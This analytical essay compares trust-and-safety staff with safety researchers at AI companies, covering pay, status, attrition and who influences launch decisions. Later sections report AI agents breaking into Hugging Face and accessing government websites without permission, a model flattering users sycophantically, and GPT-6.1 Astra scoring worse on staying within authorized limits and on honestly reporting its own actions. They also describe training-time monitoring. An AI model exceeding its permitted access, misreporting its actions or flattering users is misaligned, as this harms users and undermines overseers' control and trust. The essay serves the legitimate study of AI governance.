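The sociologist Andrew Abbott proposed a theory in 1981 that could explain why research has higher standing, whatever its practical value. He argued that professionals most respect colleagues whose work is "pure", meaning that it uses the profession's own knowledge and involves little else. A lawyer who argues a fine point of constitutional law has purer work than one who handles divorces, because the divorce lawyer also deals with angry spouses, hidden bank accounts and frightened children. Turning these situations into legal questions is necessary, but it brings less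 honor than answering the questions afterward.

The theory seems to fit AI companies well. A safety researcher can choose a well-defined question and remove whatever complicates it, while an enforcement analyst has an hour to decide how to handle a furious user and an ambiguous message in a language the analyst may not speak. Shulruff and Menking cite research showing that jobs that sort messy human problems into fixed categories often have low status. They compare trust-and-safety staff to the laboratory assistants of earlier centuries, who were essential to science but rarely seen.

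But the pay gap can't confirm the theory, because a shortage of researchers would produce the same gap. A comparison within trust and safety is more useful. Abbott's theory implies that people who write rules should rank above people who apply them to difficult cases. Anthropic, however, offered its policy lead for cyber harms no more than its election analyst. It offered the same range to an enforcement analyst for violence and extremism, whose work is probably among the messiest in the company. Pay is only a rough measure of respect, but these salaries don't support the theory.

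Lawyers may also respect colleagues for having powerful clients. *Work and honor in the law* (Sandefur, 2001) tested this explanation against Abbott's by analyzing how lawyers in one city judged the prestige of different kinds of legal work. If clients' power also affects prestige at AI companies, an analyst who advises large business customers would have higher standing than one who helps anonymous users, even if both jobs are equally messy. A similar survey could ask AI company staff to rank the prestige of a dozen jobs that differ in how abstract they are, whom they serve and what they pay.

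*Professional Impurities* (2020), a challenge to Abbott, argues that some kinds of impure work raise a professional's status while others lower it. A safety researcher who spends half the week briefing government ministers does very impure work and probably gains prestige from it. The theory also concerns rankings within a single profession, but safety researchers and trust-and-safety staff arguably belong to two different ones.

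### Documented and supposed attitudes

Sutskever and Yudkowsky have publicly asked for a distinction between catastrophic risk and other harms. Neither said in those statements that trust-and-safety work is worthless or that the people who do it are less able. Yudkowsky did go further about academics who study bias, guessing that they wanted to broaden the word "safety" to kill efforts against extinction.

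In the best-known report of contempt between the two groups, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in 2022 that the AI ethics and AI safety communities "despise each other", though he was new to the field and partly joking. Häggström expected to find each side trying to silence the other, but the demands for silence came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. The safety researchers he talked to almost never complained about the work of ethicists, only about being told to stop talking about extinction. Häggström mostly sympathizes with safety research, so an ethicist might have heard different things.

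None of this is evidence of how alignment researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic regard the trust-and-safety analysts there. The trust-and-safety staff who told interviewers that colleagues saw them as an obstacle were mostly talking about online platforms, which employed few alignment researchers. Some people may even look down on safety researchers instead. A researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff".

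Effective altruists sometimes recommend enforcement work, though they might be expected to dismiss it. In 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* advertised Anthropic's enforcement job on violence and extremism among openings for researchers who study whether AI systems scheme against their developers. It listed the job under "AI safety & policy" and described it as a route to "direct high impact on an important cause". The board also recommended it as a way to build skills, so some readers may see it as a step toward research. One advertisement isn't enough evidence of what most effective altruists think, and the board might not list a similar job at a dating app.

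## Do lower pay and standing drive trust-and-safety staff out?

Lower pay and standing probably lead some trust-and-safety staff to resign, but there seem to be no published figures on how many. Layoffs, disturbing material and exhaustion are better documented causes of departures. Safety researchers also leave AI companies, despite their higher pay and prestige. Most of the evidence on trust-and-safety staff comes from online platforms, while the figures from AI companies mostly cover researchers and engineers.

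### Four kinds of departure

Suppose a trust-and-safety team shrinks from 100 people to 80 in a year because the company lays off ten, five move to other teams, and five resign. A newspaper could accurately report that the team lost a fifth of its staff, but only five people chose to quit the company.

Managers may choose a trust-and-safety team for layoffs because of its low standing, since a cost center is an obvious place to look for savings, but the people who lose their jobs may have wanted to stay. Transfers are hard to interpret because an analyst who moves to the product department may be escaping low status, disturbing material or a bad manager, or may have moved at the company's request.

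Resignations and exits from the field are the only departures that could directly show that low standing pushes people out, because they are normally the employee's own choice. Even these can have other causes. An analyst who resigns to do the same work elsewhere for double the salary is unhappy with one employer's pay, not with the whole field. Someone who becomes a teacher after a layoff may have first spent a year looking for another trust-and-safety job.

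### The layoffs since 2022

After buying Twitter, Elon Musk fired 80% of its staff, and Meta, Amazon and Alphabet then made deep cuts to their trust-and-safety teams, according to CJR's *Black in Moderation* (2023). The 5Rights Foundation (2025), a children's rights charity, reports that TikTok laid off trust-and-safety staff around the world in February 2025.

UW News (2025) reported that technology companies laid off more than 500,000 people between 2022 and 2024. One of Shulruff and Menking's 47 interviewees said the cuts affected every department, but that trust and safety was "usually really gutted". If a company cut 30% of its trust-and-safety staff and 10% of everyone else, low standing would plausibly explain the difference, whereas equal cuts would probably mean the company was just saving money.

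Politics also played a part. *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety* (Dean Jackson, 2025) describes a campaign of lawsuits, congressional inquiries and threats by American conservatives who accused platforms of censorship. A team can lose jobs under this kind of pressure even if its colleagues respect it.

For *The end of trust and safety?* (2025), Moran and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners, including some from AI platforms, games and marketplaces, about this period. In Shulruff and Menking's summary, extreme content, insecure jobs, professional pressure and public misunderstanding harmed the interviewees' well-being. They also struggled with policies that didn't fit real cases, dependence on other teams, and the speed and scale of the work. Jackson quotes one participant who suspected that companies were testing "how little moderation they can do".

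These interviews are good evidence that staff felt insecure and undervalued, but not that either feeling made them resign. Job insecurity was also bound to come up in a study of layoffs. The interviews identify sources of strain, but with only 20 people spread over several industries, they can't show how common each one is at AI companies.

Fear of layoffs can raise or lower the number of resignations. Some people resign early to find a job before hundreds of colleagues start looking. Others stay in a job they dislike because there are few openings or they would lose severance pay by quitting. A low resignation rate in a shrinking industry is therefore weak evidence that staff are content.

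### From platforms to AI companies

Many people who lost jobs at platforms stayed in trust and safety or close to it. David Sullivan said in the podcast with Frazier and colleagues that some now work on AI, while others have moved to smaller platforms, universities and vendors. He saw this as a good outcome of the job losses, though he half-joked that the ones in AI might be helping to repeat the platforms' mistakes.

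The platforms' layoff figures overstate how many people the field has lost, because some of those laid off took other jobs in it. Nobody seems to have counted these moves. Someone who ended up at Anthropic or OpenAI may even have received a large raise, since both companies pay far more than the field's average.

Dissatisfied workers don't necessarily leave. In 2023, researchers at the University of Washington followed 29 laid-off US technology workers for five weeks. According to UW News, participants often described the work as unfulfilling but still planned to continue in the industry. They came from the technology industry in general, so trust-and-safety staff might answer differently.

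Some foreign staff may have less choice about leaving. *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession* (Skeadas, Louie and Roberts, 2026) notes that the Trump administration has prohibited H-1B visas for workers involved in "censorship of protected expression". An analyst from India who loses a job in California may have to leave the country, even if they like the work.

### Burnout, fear and moral injury

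Some people leave because of what they have to look at. One of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said that seeing explicit images every day "wasn't fun anymore" and that they needed to move on. Another said that child abuse material affected her less than it did many of her colleagues, who find it the hardest to deal with.

*I've Seen Enough* (2025) is one of the more careful studies of the psychological effects of moderation. It compared international contractors and US moderators with people in technical support and data labeling. Trained assessors also carried out diagnostic interviews with the US group. The researchers concluded that moderation may put some workers at higher risk of mental health problems. They did not test anyone before the job began, so some of the difference between groups may have existed already. They think the risk may extend to data labelers and to people who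 deliberately prompt AI models to give harmful answers, as some safety researchers do.

Constant urgency can wear people down even if they see little disturbing material. One of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said, "You don't unplug from Trust & Safety." Another felt unable to take sick leave because more users would see the harmful material if she didn't deal with it. Casey Newton spoke to workers at the field's annual conference in 2025 for Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* They told him that some colleagues had quit and others were doing the bare minimum. Others had taken medical leave for burnout, which often comes before a resignation.

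Threats are another reason to leave. After the release of internal Twitter messages known as the Twitter Files, some trust-and-safety workers received death and rape threats, and strangers published their personal details. CJR reports that some had to flee their homes. AI companies make most of their enforcement decisions privately, which may offer their staff some protection.

Skeadas and colleagues suggest that many trust-and-safety staff suffer from moral injury, which is damage to the conscience from committing, witnessing or failing to prevent something they believe is wrong. An analyst might suffer it after months of warnings about a scam that the company chose to ignore. The idea comes mainly from research on military veterans. Skeadas and colleagues did not measure moral injury themselves, and they call for more research on it in trust and safety.

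Moral injury comes partly from low standing, because the analyst could have prevented the harm if someone with authority had listened. Low standing may also make disturbing material harder to bear. Shulruff and Menking cite a 2023 study in which recognition of the work's importance helped moderators cope with child abuse material. Exposure to such material and low standing can therefore both contribute to the same resignation.

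### Why do people stay?

Few of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees mentioned pay or recognition when discussing their motives. Of those who did, some were attracted by the pay or excitement of working in technology, while others said such things didn't motivate them. One woman dismissed the free snacks and hoodies as "just perks."

Besides wanting to protect users, many said their colleagues kept them in the field. Others enjoyed difficult problems or decisions that affected millions of people. One found every later job a little boring. In Navaroli (2025), *Through to Thriving*, Jerrel Peterson, Spotify's director of content policy, calls trust and safety "thankless work" and advises newcomers to know why they are doing it. Alice Hunsberger, who heads trust and safety at a company that sells AI moderation tools, says that when she feels hopeless, it helps to talk to others in the field and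 remember what she has changed for the better.

All but two of the 47 interviewees still worked in trust and safety or a related job, so these are mostly the views of people who stayed. If 100 people had joined the field in 2015 and 40 had since left because of low pay, interviews with the remaining 60 would make pay look unimportant.

People may also stay despite serious complaints about pay and status. CJR's article describes interviews with six Black Americans who had worked in trust and safety at 12 companies in total. Some said their employers had hired them at too low a level or paid them less than non-Black colleagues. One negotiated a higher salary, then learned that a colleague's first offer had been the same amount. The interviewees also heard colleagues use racial slurs unnecessarily when discussing policy, and were expected to speak for all Black users.

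Yet none of the six said they would refuse the job if they could choose again, and none would discourage other Black people from taking one, although one advised, "don't stay around too long." Another had complained of low pay but said they changed career direction because they could no longer judge large amounts of hate speech. Six people can't represent the whole field, as the article acknowledges, but their accounts show that comparing the average pay of analysts and researchers can miss large differences among the analysts.

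### Safety researchers leave too

High pay and prestige don't always keep researchers either. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned after three years as a researcher at Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). He left two months before his stock options would have vested and blamed safety concerns and competitive pressure, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (2026).

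*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger was still in his job when he said this, so a sense of purpose can evidently lead some people to stay as well as lead others to resign.

Other researchers change employers. Both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI, left in 2024, and one of them, Jan Leike, went on to do similar work at Anthropic. *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) reported that Anthropic was still drawing alignment researchers away from OpenAI and that Andrea Vallone, a senior safety research lead, had left. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that Lilian Weng, who had led safety research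 at OpenAI, left a startup she co-founded because the role was harming her health. She was then reported to be rejoining OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors, rather than on safety research.

The available retention figures don't separate safety researchers from other staff. Fortune (2025) reported that the venture capital firm SignalFire put retention at 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. According to Fiona Jackson's *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (2025), Anthropic's figure is the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later. If OpenAI's figure covers the same period, Anthropic lost about 11% of these hires a year and OpenAI about 18%.

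More recent data cover only technical staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI. This ratio depends on hiring as well as retention. A company that loses 100 researchers has a ratio of 2 if it hires 200 and a ratio of 22 if it hires 2,200.

Nolan also reports that this group grew by an average of 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. If those rates held in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI about 21. The data exclude non-technical staff, so there is no matching figure for operations analysts.

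Short tenure is even less informative about whether staff are leaving. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an investor's estimate that the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months. A company whose headcount grew steadily by 152% a year would have the same median tenure even if nobody ever left.

Hiring data provide some evidence that standing affects retention at DeepMind. In 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring only two. The decline coincided with stricter rules on publishing research, including a six-month delay for some papers. Analysts at Zeki, the company that compiled the data, thought the rules might have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers. But rivals were also offering large sums in cash and shares, so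 it is hard to tell how much the rules mattered.

High standing also makes it easier to leave. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. A well-known researcher who is mildly dissatisfied may get three job offers within a week, while an unhappy analyst may get none. Researchers could therefore resign more often than analysts even if they like their jobs more.

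Pay also has opposing effects, because unvested shares give employees a reason to stay, while shares they can sell make it easier to quit. An analyst with $5 million can afford to leave a bad job when a poorer colleague can't. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* what the new wealth would mean for the company.

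### A study that could settle the question

TSPA aims to repeat its pay survey every two years and could ask whether people intend to leave. But many people who talk about resigning never do, and because the survey is anonymous, TSPA couldn't check who left.

AI companies' personnel records would provide much better evidence. A study could record the job, level, tenure, pay, unvested equity, location and hours spent on disturbing material of everyone employed on a certain date. It would then classify each departure as a resignation, layoff or transfer, and track whether those who left the company also left the field. It would mainly compare the resignation rates of analysts and safety researchers with the same level, tenure and exposure to disturbing material.

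Comparing jobs within trust and safety would help separate the causes of resignations. Anthropic's election and identity-check jobs, for example, seem to have the same advertised salary but different exposure to disturbing content. If people in jobs like election analyst resigned more often, pay would be an unlikely explanation. Safeguards engineers and enforcement analysts may see similar abuse, but engineers have technical titles and probably higher pay. If analysts resigned more often despite equal exposure, pay or standing would be a likely cause, especially since engineers can find other jobs more easily.

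Separating pay from standing is harder. A company could raise analysts' salaries without changing their titles or authority, then compare the change in their resignation rate with the change in a department whose pay stayed the same. Anthropic's advertised analyst salaries rose recently, but the value of its employees' shares also soared, so any change in resignations would be hard to attribute to salaries alone. A better test of standing would be to move a trust-and-safety team out of customer support and give it more authority at the same pay.

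The researchers should not adjust the results for burnout. If disrespect causes burnout and burnout causes resignations, comparing only people who are equally burned out would hide part of the effect of disrespect on resignations.

If 10% of researchers and 15% of analysts resigned each year, a study would have to follow nearly 700 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Anthropic probably has far fewer than 700 operations analysts, so several companies would have to combine their records, or one company would have to collect data for several years. An independent researcher could also interview people a year after they resigned, when they would need a reference less and might be more honest about why they left.

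## Who is heard before a launch?

AI companies have written procedures for giving safety researchers' findings to the people who decide on a launch, but only for a few extreme risks, such as help with biological weapons. Trust-and-safety staff mostly deal with other harms, and the companies have published few rules on when those harms would stop a release. At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decision on a launch.

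OpenAI has published the fullest account of its pre-launch procedure. The cases below rest on company statements and news reports, and the research on who gets listened to comes from hospitals, business software companies and social media.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers new models that could plausibly cause severe harm. Staff run automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from several parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. If it is unsure, it can ask for a closer study, which may involve outside experts or laboratory work.

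If a model crosses the "High" threshold, staff write a second report. It covers the ways someone could cause the harm, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend a launch, ask for more tests or find the safeguards inadequate. Above the higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards even during development.

The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone they designate, accepts or rejects its recommendations and can also decide without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. A bad test result can therefore reach senior levels of the company, but under these rules nobody below the chief executive can block a launch.

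If a competitor releases a model with the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It promises to do this only if the overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase, to announce the change, and to remain more protective than the competitor.

Other employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information. They can also report suspected violations of the framework. These rights could help an analyst who thinks the tests missed something, but OpenAI doesn't promise to provide the summary before launch.

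Some of the most important decisions now come well before a launch. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and early evidence suggested that its upcoming model Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold.

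OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring of models in training. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This gives the teams more power than the advisory group has over a launch, because the teams can apparently stop the work without waiting for an executive. Operations staff can act this quickly against a user's account, but OpenAI has not published a rule that lets them stop a product.

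OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) went further, arguing that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on a leading model. If more decisions are made during training, safety researchers will probably gain influence over them. Trust-and-safety staff may find it harder to contribute, since much of what they know comes from watching how people use a finished product.

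### Which harms have a threshold?

OpenAI tracks a risk under the framework only if it meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable and severe. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. AI must also make possible something that people could not do with the tools of about 2021, and the damage must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

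| Harm | Threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*? | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Capability tests and safeguards before launch |
| Large cyberattacks | Yes | Capability tests and safeguards before launch |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Capability tests and tighter security |
| Nuclear weapons | No, but under study | Refusals and work with the US government |
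| Political manipulation | No | Usage rules and investigations |
| Suicide and self-harm | No | Tests of replies, crisis features and human review |
| Fraud | No | Usage rules, detection and account bans |

A harm can get a lot of attention without having a threshold that would block a launch. OpenAI, for example, tests its models on difficult conversations about suicide before release but has not published a score below which it would refuse to launch. A researcher or analyst who dislikes the result therefore has to argue that it is bad enough to stop the launch.

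The criteria suit sudden disasters better than harm that builds up one person at a time. OpenAI's 2025 estimates implied that about a million users a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a new model caused one in a thousand of them to die, there would be about 1,000 additional deaths a week. These deaths would soon count as severe harm, but OpenAI might still leave them out of the framework because people could find dangerous advice about suicide online before 2021.

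OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) presented the change as a downgrading of mass manipulation. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It would instead rely on rules for the model's behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. A researcher who finds that a new model is unusually manipulative can still report it, but no threshold requires the advisory group to act. Much of the remaining work on persuasion falls to policy and operations staff.

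Persuasion returned to OpenAI's list of risks a year later, but without a threshold. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. "Harmful manipulation" is one of the framework's four risk categories and the only one without tiers of increasing danger. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

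Companies have a reasonable case for relying on monitoring, because an influence campaign depends on fake accounts, money and an audience, which are absent when a researcher tests a model in isolation. But monitoring only finds a campaign that has already started, and by then the company has customers and revenue that depend on the product.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* added a threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which has since been revised, set thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automating AI research, but none for persuasion. Each company therefore decides partly by its own judgment which harms get a threshold, and arguments over which harms matter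 most affect whose evidence its executives have to consider.

### Who has a seat?

OpenAI lists who may propose changes to its governance framework: the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. The list doesn't include a head of trust and safety or of product policy. Someone in one of those jobs might still belong to the advisory group, whose members OpenAI doesn't name, or persuade someone on the list to propose a change.

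Trust-and-safety work counts as evidence in a launch decision. To show that a model with dangerous abilities is safe to release, OpenAI may argue that its staff would catch a malicious user before the damage became unacceptable. Possible evidence includes how quickly human reviewers respond to alerts and how often testers create accounts undetected. Identity checks and permanent bans can also support this argument.

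This gives operations staff some potential influence. Suppose the company tells the advisory group that reviewers will examine every serious alert about biological weapons within an hour. If the team has enough people to do this only on weekdays, its manager can show that the safety argument is false on weekends. The manager can't make the same argument about scams, because the company doesn't need to show the group that it can control scams.

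Operations staff also prepare for launches by writing review procedures and planning how to handle urgent cases, as OpenAI's job advertisements show. But a manager may ask them only whether the queue will be ready by launch day, after someone else has decided to launch the product then.

### A model held back and a model released

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had been expected to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex the following month. According to Kanchwala (2026), *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorized limits and the other of how it reported its own actions.

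Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's researchers had raised the concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorized behavior. Beaumont called the decision a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company had chosen not to release the model.

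The case shows that safety researchers' findings can stop a launch, but the circumstances were unusually favorable. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for a slowdown. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet the US president. The same test results might have had less influence a year earlier.

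It is unclear how much the written rules contributed. The framework's thresholds measure what a model can do, whereas the two tests examined how it behaved. But OpenAI treats good behavior as a possible safeguard, so the results could have reached the advisory group that way. Jain's department could also have persuaded the chief executive directly.

OpenAI's rules were also out of date by then. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before it had any model at the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, an Astra model became the first to reach that level in cybersecurity, in September 2026. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI was still describing changes to the framework as future work. When a procedure lags behind the technology, the people involved in the launch decision have more discretion, and their standing with the chief executive probably matters more.

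In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when this could reinforce harmful ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

OpenAI wrote in its review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the new version of its model had done well on standard tests and that users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy, so the testers had no score to support their impression. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to give more weight to testers' judgment and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when the other numbers looked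 good.

The testers may not have been trust-and-safety staff, so the case is weak evidence about how OpenAI treats that group. It is better evidence about how experience is treated when nobody has yet turned it into a measurement. A crisis specialist who has read thousands of conversations may notice a dangerous tone before anyone has defined it, when it is hardest to prove.

### Two disputes over policy

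The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired its vice president of product policy, who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for erotic conversations in ChatGPT. She reportedly doubted that the company could keep the material away from teenagers. OpenAI says it fired her over a complaint about her conduct toward a colleague, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised.

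These reports suggest that a senior member of the policy staff could put her case to colleagues before a launch, but they don't establish that she lost her job for objecting. Her rank may have gotten her a hearing but not a veto. The dismissal could make others more cautious even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, because an analyst who hears about it can't examine the personnel file.

The other dispute, over whether to report a user to the police, arose after launch. In February 2026, a shooter killed several people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed the account, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police, but company leaders decided against it.

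OpenAI said it had banned the account at the time, but that the conversations didn't meet its standard for referral, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. After the attack, it loosened its criteria and told the Canadian government it would refer such an account under the new rules.

Knowing about the attack makes the employees' warning look stronger than it may have seemed in June. If they had discussed 500 similar accounts that year and only one user went on to attack anyone, reporting them all would have sent the police to 499 people who hurt nobody. OpenAI hasn't published how many such accounts there were. It is also unclear whether a report would have prevented the shooting.

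The employees were heard in the sense that their concern reached company leaders. They lost the argument under a written standard based on whether an attack was imminent, which is hard to judge from a conversation. Changing the standard probably helped the next analyst with a similar worry more than a promise to listen more carefully would have.

### Does status make people speak up?

Some concerns never reach a meeting because the person who has them keeps quiet. Ingrid Nembhard and Amy Edmondson studied this in hospitals for *Making It Safe* (2006). They surveyed staff, including doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists, in 23 intensive care units for newborns. All the units were taking part in projects to improve care.

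The study measured psychological safety, the belief that you can ask a question or admit a mistake without suffering for it. People in higher-status professions reported more of it. But the gap between professions varied from unit to unit and was smaller where staff said the doctors in charge invited and valued other people's contributions. Units with more psychological safety were also more engaged in improving their work.

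This was a survey, so it can't show that the leaders' behavior caused the difference. Leaders may find it easier to be welcoming in units that already get along. The survey also measured how safe people felt, not whether anyone acted on what they said. Medicine has a much older and more formal hierarchy than an AI company, with licenses that determine who may give which treatment.

Still, the mechanism is plausible at an AI company. Suppose a well-known researcher at a launch meeting presents a chart showing that a model is safer than the last one. An operations analyst has seen three conversations in which an early version gave terrible advice to a frightened teenager. Three cases prove little, and the analyst may worry about looking ignorant of statistics by mentioning them. The analyst can speak up more easily if the person running the meeting asks for such cases before the researcher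 presents the chart.

Pay could also affect whether people speak up. Unvested shares give them a reason to keep quiet as well as to stay, so whether researchers feel freer to speak than analysts may depend on how much of their equity has vested.

### Influence without authority

The closest research on product decisions is about AI ethics staff. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States between February and July 2023. They were current or recent employees of eight companies, five that sold mainly to businesses and three that ran social media. Their tasks included measuring harm, testing products for weaknesses and advising on fixes. Some had "trust and safety" in their job descriptions, but the researchers left out anyone who didn't work mainly on AI ethics.

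These staff found it much easier to measure a problem than to get it fixed. A fix, unlike a measurement, may delay a launch or remove a feature. One interviewee built a fairness measure into the company's testing system, then found it harder to get people to act on it. Another, at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, joined an important project three months before its release and learned that it didn't matter "what you find or what you think".

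While bargaining over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it considered that feature exciting and easy to sell. It then chose to accept the ethics team's stricter recommendations for other parts of the system.

The most effective argument was that the law required something. According to one interviewee, a single lawyer saying so would override any amount of disagreement among executives. Staff also gained power during a crisis, when a company wanted a problem fixed quickly, and some used the opportunity to start longer projects.

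Outside a crisis, many safety staff argued that making products safer made them better. They presented false or offensive answers as defects that would drive customers away, and unequal treatment of users as a threat to growth. Some sincerely believed this, while others used it as a tactic. This argument also let them avoid debates about values that they would probably have lost.

Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. Problems that affected few users, broke no law and cost money to fix were unlikely to be addressed. One engineer wanted to promote better local content for civic life, but the product team objected that so little material wouldn't affect its main goals.

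The same approach would work better for some trust-and-safety problems at an AI company than for others. An analyst can easily present wrongful account bans as a product defect, since paying customers complain about them. Harm to people who never use the product, such as those scammed by someone using it, is harder to present this way.

The researchers didn't interview the product teams, who might have described some of the rejected proposals as vague or impractical. Several interviewees thought product managers should make the final decision, because they also had to consider cost and usefulness. The interviews took place in 2023, when companies were hurrying to add generative AI to their products and some were laying off ethics staff.

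### What else could explain who is heard?

Low status may explain why a company ignores a warning, but the simplest alternative explanation is that executives respond to measurable evidence. Researchers had test results for GPT-6.1 Astra, while GPT-4o's testers had an impression. The ethics staff's experience suggests that measurements help but aren't enough, since product teams could ignore a fairness score.

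Formal authority probably matters more than prestige. Of the 26 people in Ahlawat and colleagues' study, at least 19 were engineers or product or project managers. Those jobs are highly regarded in the technology industry, but these people struggled because they didn't control the product. A lawyer who could cite a regulation could succeed where they failed. At OpenAI, the head of safety systems has a recognized role in safety governance and can publicly say that a model isn't good enough.

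An AI agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is also a commercial problem, because it is a worse product and could expose the company and its customers to lawsuits. OpenAI also had the predecessor to fall back on. By contrast, early users of the sycophantic GPT-4o seemed to like it, and an adult mode might have attracted subscribers. When safety and sales conflict, a warning from someone respected is not enough for safety to prevail.

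These explanations fit the known cases at least as well as status does. But status can affect how much evidence and authority trust-and-safety staff have before anyone reaches a decision. A company that respects its analysts is more likely to assign an engineer to turn their observations into a test and to give their manager a place on the advisory group. If it treats them as a cost center, it may do neither, and executives could then decide every launch only on the evidence in front of them and still hear less from trust and safety.

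### How could weaker voices get a hearing?

The most direct remedy would be to set launch thresholds for more harms. OpenAI could commit, for example, not to release a model that does worse than its predecessor on a test of difficult conversations about suicide. Analysts would then have a reason to help design the test, and they wouldn't need to win an argument before every launch. But staff might train a model to do well on the test without making it much safer, so the company would have to keep adding new cases.

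In *Advancing Trust & Safety*, written for the children's charity 5Rights, Evans (2025) proposes broader changes. Evans, a former lawyer who has worked at TikTok, wants trust-and-safety professionals to have a mandate to change, delay, halt or withdraw products, including AI systems, if the company hasn't reduced the risks enough. Their leaders would report directly to the chief executive, and safety targets would have the same status as other business goals.

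The power to halt launches could make a team too cautious. If the team approves a product that hurts someone, people will want to know why, but few notice the benefits that users miss during an unnecessary delay. A company could limit this problem by letting the team delay a launch for two weeks, after which the chief executive would have to accept the team's advice or overrule it in writing.

Evans also recommends keeping written records of the advice that trust-and-safety staff give senior leaders, including advice the leaders reject. This would cost little and make it harder for an executive to claim later that nobody had warned them. It would also help staff get promoted, because a new manager could find a record of their correct warnings. But lawyers may worry that the records would come up in a lawsuit, and managers might ask staff to raise their concerns in person instead.

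Another proposal, from Evans, is to give trust-and-safety professionals "differentiated — but equivalent" rewards to protect their independence. For example, a company might pay them as well as product staff without tying their bonuses to the number of new users. This is harder at an AI company where everyone holds shares, because the staff who should be questioning a launch can make money if it succeeds.

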